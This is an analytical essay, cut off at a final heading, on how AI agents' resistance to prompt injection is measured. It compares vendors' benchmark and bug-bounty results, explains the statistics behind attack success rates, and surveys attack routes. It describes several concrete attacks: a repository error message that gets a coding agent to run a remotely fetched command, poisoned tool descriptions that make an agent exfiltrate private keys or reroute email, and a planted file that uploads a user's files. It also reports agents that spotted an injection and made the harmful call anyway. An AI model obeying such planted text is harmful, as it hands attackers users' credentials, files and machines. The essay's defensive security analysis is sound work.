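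The new attacks are probably the main reason for the increase. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also rose, from 20.0% in Anthropic's July card to 27.0% in OpenAI's figure for a similar set of attacks, and Anthropic's classifiers can't have affected that increase. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI may have tested Sol under different conditions. Still, a higher score in September than in July doesn't by itself show that a model is weaker, because the test may be harder.

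Fable 5.1's score was low overall but varied between settings. An attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts was 4.1% in graphical computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Tool use had been the most vulnerable setting in the public competition but was the least vulnerable here. However, Anthropic reports only five successes in 7,124 runs of the benchmark on Fable 5.1. At least one must have been in coding, so the 4.1% is based on at most four. A few more or fewer would change that figure considerably, though the overall rate would remain low.

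Three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in its card.

### Fairness between companies

A shared benchmark is useful because companies' own figures are hard to compare. As VentureBeat pointed out, OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 gave a single robustness score for prompt injection, 0.963 on known attacks against connectors, where higher is better. That score is little help in comparing GPT-5.5 with a Claude model. The IPI scores come from the same attacks, but two differences in treatment affect them.

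Models that people attacked in the competitions are at a disadvantage on the benchmark, because some of the attacks suit their particular weaknesses. The targets in the first-quarter competition included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic marked their scores as not directly comparable with the others. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had not been targets. By September, Anthropic had stopped reporting scores for any model that had been a target.

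Leaving out the targets doesn't remove the whole problem, because models from one company tend to resemble each other. Attacks that participants developed on Sonnet 4.6 may work better on a later Claude model than on a GPT model, which would put Anthropic at a disadvantage. However, Gray Swan gave companies in the earlier competition the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones so that they could train defences. A company that used these attacks well would have an advantage over one that never received any. Gray Swan withholds the remaining attacks from the companies to protect later tests.

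Gray Swan also tests Claude models without their defences against prompt injection, such as input-side probes, but tests other companies' models in their publicly available form, which may include extra safeguards. Any advantage from this should go to the other companies, so it can't explain Anthropic's lead. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra, 8.5%, includes safeguards and is still well above Fable 5.1's 1.0%.

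Qwen 3.8 was not run on the computer-use part of the September test, so its overall score leaves out the setting where Fable 5.1 did worst. The two models' overall scores therefore aren't comparable.

Anthropic isn't neutral either. It proposed the original competition and helped design the benchmark on which its models lead. OpenAI, Meta and two government bodies also took part, so the test is unlikely to have been rigged for Claude. It seems safe to conclude that Claude models resist these attacks better than their rivals, but the exact ratios are less reliable.

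### Live bug bounties

A live bug bounty avoids the main weakness of a replayed benchmark because people attack the new model itself. Anthropic reported its first live bug bounty in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. For one week, expert attackers recruited through Gray Swan competed for prizes in 12 scenarios, four each in tool use, coding and browser use. They didn't know which model they were attacking, and each could submit at most one successful attack per scenario on each model. Opus 4.8 was more robust than Sonnet 4.6 and comparable models from other companies, but less robust than Opus 4.7.

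A second bounty, for Claude Sonnet 5, had 11 new scenarios: four in tool use, four in coding and three in computer use. Anthropic reports an attack success rate of 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, against 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model was 14.29%.

The tie between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 conceals small differences, as the rates by setting show (in per cent):

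| Model | Tool use | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.83 | 3.30 | 0.45 |

Computer use was the weakest setting for Fable 5.1 on the benchmark, but here it was the strongest or joint strongest for two of the three Claude models. Each setting had only three or four scenarios, so one unusually easy scenario could determine how the settings rank. The published results don't show that one kind of agent is generally safer than another.

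As in the benchmark, Claude models ran without the extra protections in Anthropic's products, while other companies' models ran as sold. The rates also aren't comparable with those in the public competition. Each attacker could add only one success per scenario and model but any number of failures, which lowers the success rate. The attackers also had only a week, and Shade found a much larger gap between Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 in coding than they did.

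Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were not part of the second bounty because Anthropic had withdrawn them in response to a US export control directive. The September card for Fable 5.1 reports no bounty, so that model's 1.0% comes entirely from attacks that people wrote against other models.

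## What an attack success rate counts

In Gray Swan's public competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, but at least once in 35% of scenarios. Both numbers are attack success rates, and comparing a per-attempt rate with a per-scenario rate can be badly misleading.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss an earlier paper that reported an 89% success rate for its new jailbreaking method against Llama 2 13B Chat, and 31% for an established method. The new method got 392 responses to each harmful request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while the established method got only one. A request with a 1% chance of working on each try would work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model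 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses more random. They got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. In another study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge.

### Three measures

Suppose a test has N scenarios with K attempts in each, and s_i is the number of successful attempts in scenario i.

- The attempt-level success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts, (s_1 + … + s_N) / (N × K).
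- The scenario-level success rate is the number of scenarios where s_i is at least 1, divided by N.
- Success within k attempts is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. For each scenario, a tester can estimate it as 1 − C(K − s_i, k) / C(K, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain a success.

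With k = 1, the third measure equals the attempt-level rate, and with k = K it equals the scenario-level rate.

Anthropic has changed its labels for these two measures. Its November 2025 card gave Shade's results for "1 attempt" and "200 attempts", while its 2026 cards from July onwards have columns for attempts and scenarios, which appear to be the same measures. In coding, Opus 4.5 with thinking had a rate of 0.3% at one attempt. This must be an average over many attempts, because if each of the 40 scenarios had been tried only once, a single success would have made the rate 2.5%.

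### Why repetition helps less than expected

If every attempt succeeded independently with the same probability p, all k attempts would fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from an earlier competition with 44 scenarios and 22 models. They took up to five successful attacks for each combination of scenario and model, 4,700 in all, and measured success within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic has since retired the benchmark.

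Anthropic's November 2025 card shows the results for Opus 4.5 in charts, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the numbers as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for 10 and 63% for 100. One chart covers only indirect injections, and another adds direct attacks and jailbreaks. The article doesn't specify which chart it used, but the arithmetic is the same for either. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts about 38% within 10 attempts, slightly above the reported 33.6%, and 99% within 100, far above the reported 63%.

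The formula is wrong because it assumes that all scenarios are equally difficult. When some are much easier than others, successes concentrate in the easy ones, and repeat successes in the same scenario don't increase the number of scenarios broken. For a given success rate per attempt, unequal difficulty can therefore only lower the share of scenarios an attacker breaks within k attempts.

A simple model fits the three figures for Opus 4.5: attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and have a 7.5% chance per attempt in the other 63%. The average success rate across all scenarios is then 4.7% for one attempt. Applying the formula to the vulnerable scenarios raises that overall rate to 34% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100.

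Real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly, and the fit doesn't show that the other 37% are safe. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in those scenarios, the three figures would hardly change, but an attacker with 10,000 attempts at each would succeed in most of them. Extrapolating a success rate far beyond the number of attempts tested is therefore risky.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in jailbreaking data covering 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts fell much more slowly for most models, because a few prompts had a tiny chance of success on each attempt. Llama 3 8B was an exception because attackers succeeded on every prompt within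 the attempts allowed, so no resistant prompts were left to slow the average.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose estimating how the chance of success varies between prompts, then using that estimate to forecast success over more attempts. In simulations, this needed far less data than extending the average curve. But the method still relies on a guess about chances too small for the test to detect. For example, if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 200 attempts will all fail about 82% of the time.

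Direct evidence also shows that scenarios differ this much. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports a test of 21 scenarios, each run 50 times against the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where they never succeeded.

In NIST's *Technical Blog*, CAISI staff describe repeating attacks with five harmful goals 25 times each on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Repetition raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an equal and independent chance of success, at least one success in 25 would have been virtually certain.

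### Clustering in the Shade tests

According to Anthropic's July 2026 card, Shade made 200 coding attempts in each of 40 scenarios against Claude Opus 5 with thinking, and 0.56% of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, or about 45. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, each would have had a 67% chance of at least one success, so Shade would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios. It did so in 13, averaging three or four successes in each.

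The clustering was even stronger in computer use. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, and all 15 successes came in one of the 14 scenarios. If every scenario had been equally likely to produce a success, about nine of them would have had at least one.

The table compares the equal-chance prediction with the reported result for each of these tests and for two earlier Shade tests. All figures are percentages, and the Shade results are for models with thinking and without additional safeguards.

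| Test | One attempt | Attempts allowed (number) | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming, Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 10 | 38 | 33.6 |
| Agent Red Teaming, Opus 4.5 | 4.7 | 100 | 99 | 63.0 |
| CAISI's five goals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57 | 25 | 100 | 80 |
| Shade, coding, Opus 4.5 | 0.3 | 200 | 45 | 10.0 |
| Shade, computer use, Opus 4.6 | 17.8 | 200 | 100 | 78.6 |
| Shade, coding, Opus 5 | 0.56 | 200 | 67 | 32.5 |
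| Shade, computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54 | 200 | 66 | 7.1 |

The last two rows have almost the same attempt-level rate, but Shade broke a much larger share of the coding scenarios. Models can also rank differently on the two measures. In Anthropic's September computer-use test, Shade succeeded twice against Claude Fable 5.1, in two scenarios, and five times against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore looks better when counting attempts, and Opus 5 looks better when counting scenarios. Anthropic regards the difference between two and five successes as noise, so neither ranking deserves much weight.

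### Which rate a defender needs

The attempt-level rate suits an attack that sends the same email to many people. If a thousand inboxes receive it and an agent reads each copy, a rate of 0.56% means about six hijacked agents. Each recipient's risk is about 1 in 180, but the sender is very likely to hijack at least one agent.

This estimate assumes that the email is as effective as the average attempt in the test and that the recipients' tasks resemble the average scenario. A competent attacker would send their best attack and aim it at a vulnerable kind of task. Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in only one computer-use scenario, where 7.5% of attempts worked. An average attempt sent to a thousand users in that scenario would hijack about 75 agents, compared with about five at the overall rate of 0.54%. A single mailing may also do much better or worse than average, since every recipient gets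 the same text.

An attacker targeting one particular company can keep trying and needs only one success. The relevant measure for that company is the chance of at least one success within k attempts, where k is the number of tries the attacker gets before someone notices. The July result suggests that an attacker with 200 tries at a coding agent running Opus 5 has a 13 in 40 chance of success in a typical scenario. With 15 tries, the chance would be at most about 8%, a limit that assumes the 45 successes were spread as evenly as possible over the 13 vulnerable scenarios.

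Even the scenario-level rate can understate the risk to an organisation whose agent does many kinds of work, because an attacker may be able to choose which task to target. If the agent regularly performed all 40 coding tasks, its resistance in 27 of them wouldn't help much against an attacker who had found one of the other 13.

### What a small test can establish

In the July computer-use test, Anthropic also reported that attacks on Opus 5 with thinking off succeeded 0.39% of the time without probes and 0.43% with them. The difference is one success in 2,800 attempts (11 versus 12), which Anthropic calls indistinguishable from noise, so it isn't evidence that the probes made the agent easier to hijack.

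A mistake in the set-up mattered more, and no calculation of sampling error would have revealed it. Gray Swan later discovered that those runs had left a form of thinking switched on. In September, with thinking actually off, the rate without probes was 3.57%, roughly nine times the earlier rate. Anthropic had changed other conditions too, so the correction may not explain the whole increase.

The true rate may also be above zero when the measured rate is zero. Anthropic's February 2026 card reported that Shade never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, with or without thinking. The other models' scenario-level rates in that test are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits a set of 40 scenarios. If a share q of all possible scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 40 would contain no vulnerable ones with probability (1 − q)^40. This probability is 5% when q is about 7%, so the true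 share could be as high as about 7% at 95% confidence. With 14 scenarios, the same calculation gives about 19%.

The 8,000 attempts aren't independent, so they don't justify an upper limit of about 0.04% on the attempt-level rate. The 200 attempts in each scenario share a task, an injection point and a harmful goal. They give a good estimate of how vulnerable the agent is in that scenario, but little evidence about other scenarios. An adaptive attacker can also reuse a trick that has just worked, so one discovery can produce a run of successes.

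All 15 successful attacks on Opus 5 in computer use came from one scenario, so the 0.54% success rate depends heavily on which scenarios Gray Swan included. Without that scenario, the rate would have been zero, and with a second one like it, the rate would have been about 1%. The standard error calculated from the variation between scenarios is about 0.54 percentage points, as large as the rate itself. Treating all 2,800 attempts as independent understates this uncertainty, giving a 95% margin of error of about 0.27 points.

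Comparisons between models on the same scenarios are somewhat more reliable, because each model faces the same mix of easy and hard cases. These comparisons still depend on which cases the testers chose.

The limits of 7% and 19% assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the situations agents meet, but people designed them to cover particular risks, and nobody knows how common each kind of scenario is in real use. The limits also apply only to the attacker in the test. In November 2025, Shade had no successes against Opus 4.5 with thinking in computer use, but by February a stronger version of Shade had succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios, far above the 19% limit.

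### What counts as an attempt and as a success

The choice of denominator can change an attack success rate considerably. In the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues counted every trial run as an attempt, even though participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts, so dividing by submissions instead would have raised the overall success rate from 3.2% to 12.8%.

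In its early browser tests, Anthropic divided the number of successful attacks by the number of injections the model had viewed. This avoids giving a model credit for never opening the page with the attack, but it means different models may face different sets of attacks.

Testers must also decide whether each attempt succeeded. They use a programmatic check, a judge model or both, as in most of the competition's scenarios. Anthropic's November 2025 browser test used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Anthropic said that Haiku missed almost no real successes but sometimes counted failed attempts as successes, so the measured rates would tend to be too high. By February, Anthropic had switched to a programmatic check.

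Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how a judge's mistakes change the measured success rate. If the true success rate is a, and the judge recognises a share t of real successes and wrongly passes a share f of failures, the expected measured rate is t × a + f × (1 − a). Suppose the judge recognises every success and wrongly passes 1% of failures. If the true rate is 50%, the expected measured rate is 50.5%, which hardly matters, but if the true rate is 0.5%, the expected measured rate is about 1.5%, three times the true rate.

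False successes inflate the scenario-level rate even more. If a judge has an independent 1% chance of marking each failed attempt as a success, it will report at least one success in about 87% of scenarios where all 200 attempts failed, and those scenarios will be counted as broken.

Using the same judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which attacks on two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each model, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a jailbreaking study in which judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

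A programmatic check is more consistent, but it can miss harm that its designers didn't anticipate, such as an agent leaking the target file through a tool the check doesn't cover. It also usually counts all successes equally. In the CAISI tests published by NIST, the five harmful goals ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The 57% average gives them equal weight. CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately, partly because one of the goals that often succeeded, running a malicious script, was also highly consequential.

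## Where hostile text enters: repositories, MCP servers, local files and screens

An overall attack success rate averages over the places where an attacker could plant text. For coding and computer-use agents, these are mainly code repositories, MCP servers, files on the user's machine and the screen. They differ in who can write to them, what the agent can do after reading the text, and how likely a person is to notice it.

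These routes overlap. A repository's README can reach an agent when a developer clones the repository, when an MCP server fetches the file from GitHub, or when a browser displays it. The author and text are the same each time, but the agent gets different clues about where the text came from.

### Repositories

A coding agent typically reads a repository's documentation, code and comments, along with any error messages the code produces. Anyone can publish a public repository, and a stranger can usually open an issue or propose a change in someone else's. Most projects also depend on packages that other people wrote, and the agent may read text from those packages when an installation fails.

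Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, showed how ordinary planted text can look. They published the attack through 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems. They set up a repository for an invented software tool and asked Claude Code to get it running. The agent read the setup notes and installed the required packages. When it tried to use the tool, it got an error message with instructions to run an initialisation command first. The agent ran the command, which started a script that fetched an attacker-controlled setting from outside the repository and executed it. This opened an interactive command line on the developer's machine.

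An attacker in that position has the developer's permissions, so they can read stored access keys or install a backdoor. The developer's terminal showed only two lines, saying that setup had started and that the environment was ready. The attacker can also replace the fetched command without changing the repository, so someone who inspects the repository later may not find out what ran.

SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* reported that the attack raises no red flags because the repository contains no malicious instructions or code. This slightly overstates how well the attack is hidden. The repository does contain a script that executes whatever an outside source returns, and a careful reviewer would object to that even without knowing what would be returned. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users everything a setup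 command will run, including any scripts it starts and anything those scripts download.

The demonstration is also a borderline case of prompt injection. The planted instruction was to initialise the software, which fits a request to get the software running, and a human developer following the same notes might well have done the same. Training a model to ignore instructions that conflict with the user's request wouldn't help much, because the visible instruction doesn't conflict with it. Hall and Engelbrecht report that the attack worked but don't give a success rate.

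An attacker can also hide instructions in code that a project depends on. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a proof-of-concept attack in which instructions in a library's source code led Claude Code to run the attacker's code.

Some repository files can do harm without the model reading them. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three vulnerabilities in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the simplest case, a repository included a settings file with a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically. Claude Code read its settings at startup, so a developer who had copied the repository just to review a proposed change would run the attacker's command before being asked whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the settings. A test of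 how often the model follows planted instructions couldn't have found the problem, because the model wasn't involved.

### MCP servers

Besides tool results, an MCP server sends the agent a description of each tool, explaining what it does and what inputs it needs. These descriptions are in the model's input from the start, so a description can influence the agent even if the agent never uses the tool.

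An MCP server's author writes its tool descriptions, but other people write much of the text in its results. A non-malicious server can therefore return a hostile email or web page. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks and then loads a poisoned README into the model's input. If the agent then sends data to the attacker, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

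Users can inspect an MCP server that runs on their own machine and keep it at a fixed version, but the operator of a remote server can change its behaviour at any time after users approve it.

Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) drew attention to poisoned tool descriptions with two attacks on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the first, a tool for adding two numbers had instructions hidden in its description. The agent followed them, reading the user's private keys and passing them to the tool as an extra input. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show the full input, so the user couldn't see the keys.

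In the second attack, Cursor was connected to a trusted email server as well as the malicious one. The description of the adding tool made the agent use the trusted email tool to send every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent never mentioned the new recipient, whose address appeared only in the inputs to the email tool. A user who checked which tools had run would have seen only the trusted email tool.

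Invariant Labs recommends showing users the complete MCP tool descriptions and using a checksum to detect later changes. A checksum would stop a server from swapping in a different description after the first one passes inspection, but it only helps if the original was harmless.

Invariant's report gives no success rates. In *QueryIPI*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured them for a harder version of the attack, in which one poisoned tool description must make a coding agent run the attacker's command whatever the user asks. The description competes with the user's request, the developer's instructions and all the other tools. A language model rewrote it for up to 20 rounds, using the agent's responses to identify why earlier versions had failed.

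The researchers optimised the attack on simulations of five coding products, including Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They built these from leaked copies of the products' internal prompts, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the model. After optimisation on eight user requests, the attack succeeded in 87% of test cases on average, compared with 50% for handwritten descriptions adapted from earlier work. On the real products, the optimised attack succeeded 50% of the time and the handwritten one 2%. The real products evidently had protections that the simulations lacked, and these stopped nearly all the handwritten attacks that had worked in the simulations but fewer than half of the optimised ones.

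Keeping the internal prompt secret helps only if no version of it leaks. In a simulation by Xie and colleagues with two practice requests, the attack succeeded 70% of the time with the exact prompt, 71% with a related prompt from public sources, and 20% with none. The attack was rather specific to the model. Descriptions optimised on Claude worked 26% of the time on average when the researchers replaced it with GPT-5, Grok 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. They took the user requests from general chatbot conversations, so the rates could differ in ordinary programming sessions.

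Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested far more systems with a fixed set of 45 attack scenarios. They ran these on 18 models through 11 frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and through OpenAI's interface without a framework. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a result. By model, the rate ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro.

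None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hostile text, and attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 set-ups. The success rate was lowest in the AG2 framework, at 4.6%, because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed. Pydantic AI had the next lowest rate, 16.6%, because it does not load two tools with the same name, which blocked attacks that imitated a legitimate tool.

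Shaikh and Montaruli planted a secret in the agent's files and ran a server to check whether the secret reached it. It did in only 12.1% of the 2,113 successful attacks, but this probably understates the harm. In about half of the successes, the agent called a tool on the malicious server that logged the call but forwarded nothing. A real attacker could have built that tool to do anything with the data it received.

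In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model's own text identified the prompt injection, but the model then made the harmful call anyway. A person reading along would have had a warning, but perhaps not enough time to act on it.

Shaikh and Montaruli also tried a simple scanner that searched descriptions for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and 7.2% of a set of harmless descriptions. They sent five reports of their findings to four vendors, who rejected all five. Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no part of the industry accepts responsibility for the problem.

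### Local files

A downloaded document is the simplest kind of hostile local file. Anthropic describes an attack on Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for general office work, that an outside party reported. Cowork ran in a virtual machine that could contact only approved internet addresses. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Anthropic now blocks requests that use any key except the one it issued for the session.

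Developers also use project instruction files, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, to tell the agent how a project works and what rules to follow. Whoever controls a repository can write one, and so can an agent that has already read hostile text elsewhere. The agent reloads the file at the start of each session, so an attack can outlast the web page or email that began it. The user may not notice, because they may have no reason to reopen a file they wrote months ago. Anthropic sees the same danger in saved memories and in the files that scheduled agents keep between runs, and it expects developers to check more of this material when a session starts.

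Skills are instruction files, often bundled with scripts, that users install to teach an agent a particular job. The agent loads a skill when the skill's description matches the user's request. *MalSkillBench* (2026) compares skills to third-party software packages, since both bring in someone else's code. But a skill also contains instructions in ordinary language, and the user installed it because they wanted the agent to follow them.

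This makes it hard to say what the agent should refuse. *Skill-Inject* (2026) is a benchmark with 30 injections that an agent should never carry out and 41 that could be legitimate in some settings. For example, a step that copies project files to an outside server might be a company's routine backup or data theft, so an agent that refused every such step would also break legitimate skills.

Crude attacks through skills can fail completely where optimised ones usually work. *SkillJect* (2026) tested both kinds on Claude Code with four underlying models. Openly malicious instructions in skills never succeeded with any of the models. The paper's automated attack succeeded 80.7% of the time on average, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it better than the other three. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) disguised real shell commands as the contents of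 harmless-looking skills and also found large differences between agents. In its data-theft tests, the attack success rate was 95.5% for the Gemini agent and 38.5% for the Qwen agent.

Real attackers seem to prefer an easier method than prompt injection. *MalSkillBench* collected 703 malicious skills from the wild and found almost no prompt injection in them, while 86.3% relied on impersonating a software dependency. If a skill can get an agent to run malicious code directly, the attacker has little need to manipulate the model with words. Prompt injection may also be undercounted, because a subtle sentence in a long instruction file is harder to identify than a fake package. Still, someone deciding whether to install a skill should probably worry about its code at least as much as its text.

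### Screens

Anyone whose words or pictures appear on the screen can give input to a computer-use agent, including people who send emails or chat messages, advertisers, and strangers commenting on a forum. A screenshot doesn't record who wrote each part of it, so the model has to infer from layout and appearance whether a box is a system warning or an advertisement designed to look like one. A wrong guess can put the computer's files, its settings and the user's logged-in accounts at risk.

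*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) tests whether text on a website can lead to damage on the user's computer. It connects a virtual Linux desktop to working copies of a forum, a shared file store and a workplace chat. The user wants to install software, change a setting or set up a project, and the agent finds instructions on one of these sites, where an attacker has added text saying that another step must come first. The benchmark pairs each of 9 user tasks with each of 24 harmful goals. Each pair has four versions, which vary how specific the user's request is and whether the attacker writes in plain language or code, for a total of 864 cases.

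The attacker can add text only where an ordinary user could, such as in a comment or message. Liao and colleagues left out pop-ups and other changes to the page because forum users can't make them. This is realistic for those sites, but the results don't cover hostile websites, whose owners can display any pop-up they like.

In the main tests, the agent starts with the attacker's text already on the screen. The researchers chose this setup because GPT-4o often failed to find the right page. They ran each case three times and counted the attack as successful if any run achieved the harmful goal. They also used a language model to judge whether the agent had tried to achieve that goal.

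Attempts were often much more common than successes. In the data-theft tests, the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to leak files through the forum or the file store in about half of the cases but never succeeded. In the chat service, it tried in 82% of cases and succeeded in 27%. Liao and colleagues suggest that agents may give more weight to a direct message than to a public comment, and that sending a file is natural in a chat. Leaking a file through chat is also easier, so the other two sites were probably protected in part by the agent's lack of skill.

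Liao and colleagues found support for this when they reran 50 of the most successful attack cases from the start of the task. The attack success rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 100% to 50%, partly because the agent often failed to reach the page. Claude Opus 4.5 navigated much better, and attacks on it succeeded 83% of the time. Opus 4.6 identified the injection in half of the cases and carried out the attack in the other half.

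A user watching the screen could see the agent go off course, but many people use these agents so they don't have to watch. Operator, OpenAI's computer-use agent, paused for the user's approval before critical actions and when it detected a possible injection. The attack success rate was 7.6% when the researchers assumed the user would stop the attack at these pauses, and 30.9% when they assumed the user would approve everything. Claude Code users readily approve permission prompts, so the second assumption may be closer to real behaviour.

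Liao and colleagues also tried replacing screenshots with an accessibility tree, a structured text list of the items on the screen. This could reduce attack success, but it could also make agents worse at their tasks. A filter that reads only text would miss text inside pictures. In *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), attacks that used images or other non-text material succeeded 38.7% of the time, compared with 22.6% for poisoned tool descriptions and similar attacks.

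### Comparing the routes

Those studies used different agents, goals and attackers, so we can't use their success rates to tell which route is most dangerous. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several routes on one platform with more than 50 simulated services, such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An automated attacker could plant text in the user's prompt, tool descriptions, skills, or environment content such as emails, calendar entries and reviews. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against three of the agents when the attacker used only one route. In the prompt column, the user is the attacker.

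| Agent and model | Prompt | Tool | Skill | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 27.8 | 19.7 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 49.3 | 41.7 | 83.3 | 22.2 |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2 | 63.4 | 83.3 | 26.7 |

For all three agents, attacks through tools and skills succeeded more often than attacks through the environment. Chen and colleagues suggest in the DTap paper that agents treat emails and web content as external but trust tools and skills as they would their own instructions. That seems plausible, especially for skills, which users install for the agent to follow.

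The skill figures are all multiples of one-eighteenth, so they may rest on only 18 attacks that used a skill alone. If so, Claude Code's 27.8% is 5 successes out of 18, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 51%. That range is too wide to rank skills against the other routes for Claude Code, but the gap between skills and the environment is large enough to be convincing for the other two agents.

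How Chen and colleagues chose the attacks also limits the comparison. Every attack had already succeeded against a different agent running GPT-5.1, after up to ten rounds of refinement. The table therefore shows how well working attacks carried over to other agents, but not how hard it was to find one for each route. The tasks and goals also differed between routes. A fairer test would give the attacker the same goal and the same number of attempts through each route.

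Attackers can also combine routes. In one DTap attack, an email, a chat message and a calendar note each contained a harmless-looking request, but together they led the agent to send money to the attacker. With GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's software, attacks that combined a tool with the environment succeeded 65.6% of the time, compared with 50.1% for attacks that used tools alone. For Claude Code, the two rates were almost the same (32.1% and 31.4%).

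The DTap tests also suggest that the harness matters more than Shaikh and Montaruli found. Indirect attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 46.7% of the time in OpenAI's software and 35.6% in OpenClaw, another agent. Both findings can be right. Shaikh and Montaruli mostly tested libraries that pass tool descriptions straight to the model, and they gave every model the same instructions. OpenClaw is a more complete product that has its own protective instructions and limits the agent to one tool call at a time.

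None of these results separates repositories from the other routes. Chen and colleagues report that indirect attacks on Claude Code succeeded 56.0% of the time in coding tasks, more than twice its overall rate of 25.2%. In Gray Swan's public competition, by contrast, coding had the lowest success rate of the three settings. Both results combine several ways of planting text.

Anthropic doesn't break down Shade's published coding results by repository, MCP server and local file, so they can't be used to rank these three routes either.

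The final table sets out the four routes. Its success rates come from different tests and don't form a ranking.

| Route | Who can write to it | What the agent sees | What it can do next | What a person might notice | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Owners, contributors, people who open issues, authors of dependencies | Documentation, code, comments and error messages | Run commands with the developer's permissions | Ordinary setup messages | Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated one attack, without a success rate |
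| MCP servers | The server's author, and anyone whose content the server returns | Tool descriptions before work starts, then tool results | Misuse any connected tool, including those on trusted servers | A familiar tool name, with the harmful input hidden | Shaikh and Montaruli: 22.9% of runs. Xie and colleagues: 50% on real coding products |
| Local files | Senders of documents, authors of skills and project files, or an agent that an attacker has already hijacked | Documents, and instructions it may load in every session | Read and upload other files, or repeat the attack later | Often nothing, unless they reread the file | *SkillJect*: 0% for plain attacks on Claude Code, 80.7% for optimised ones |
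| Screens | Website owners, advertisers, commenters, people who send messages | Pixels, with few clues to who wrote what | Act in logged-in accounts and change files or settings | Unexpected clicks, if they are watching | Liao and colleagues: 42.9% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.6% for Operator with an attentive user |

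## Results without probes, from one model to the next

Attack success rates without probes measure how well a model resists planted instructions on its own. Anthropic has published these rates for Shade since November 2025, and they vary a good deal from model to model. Some of the variation reflects real differences between the models, but Gray Swan has also strengthened the attacker more than once, and Anthropic has changed the test conditions.

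### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5

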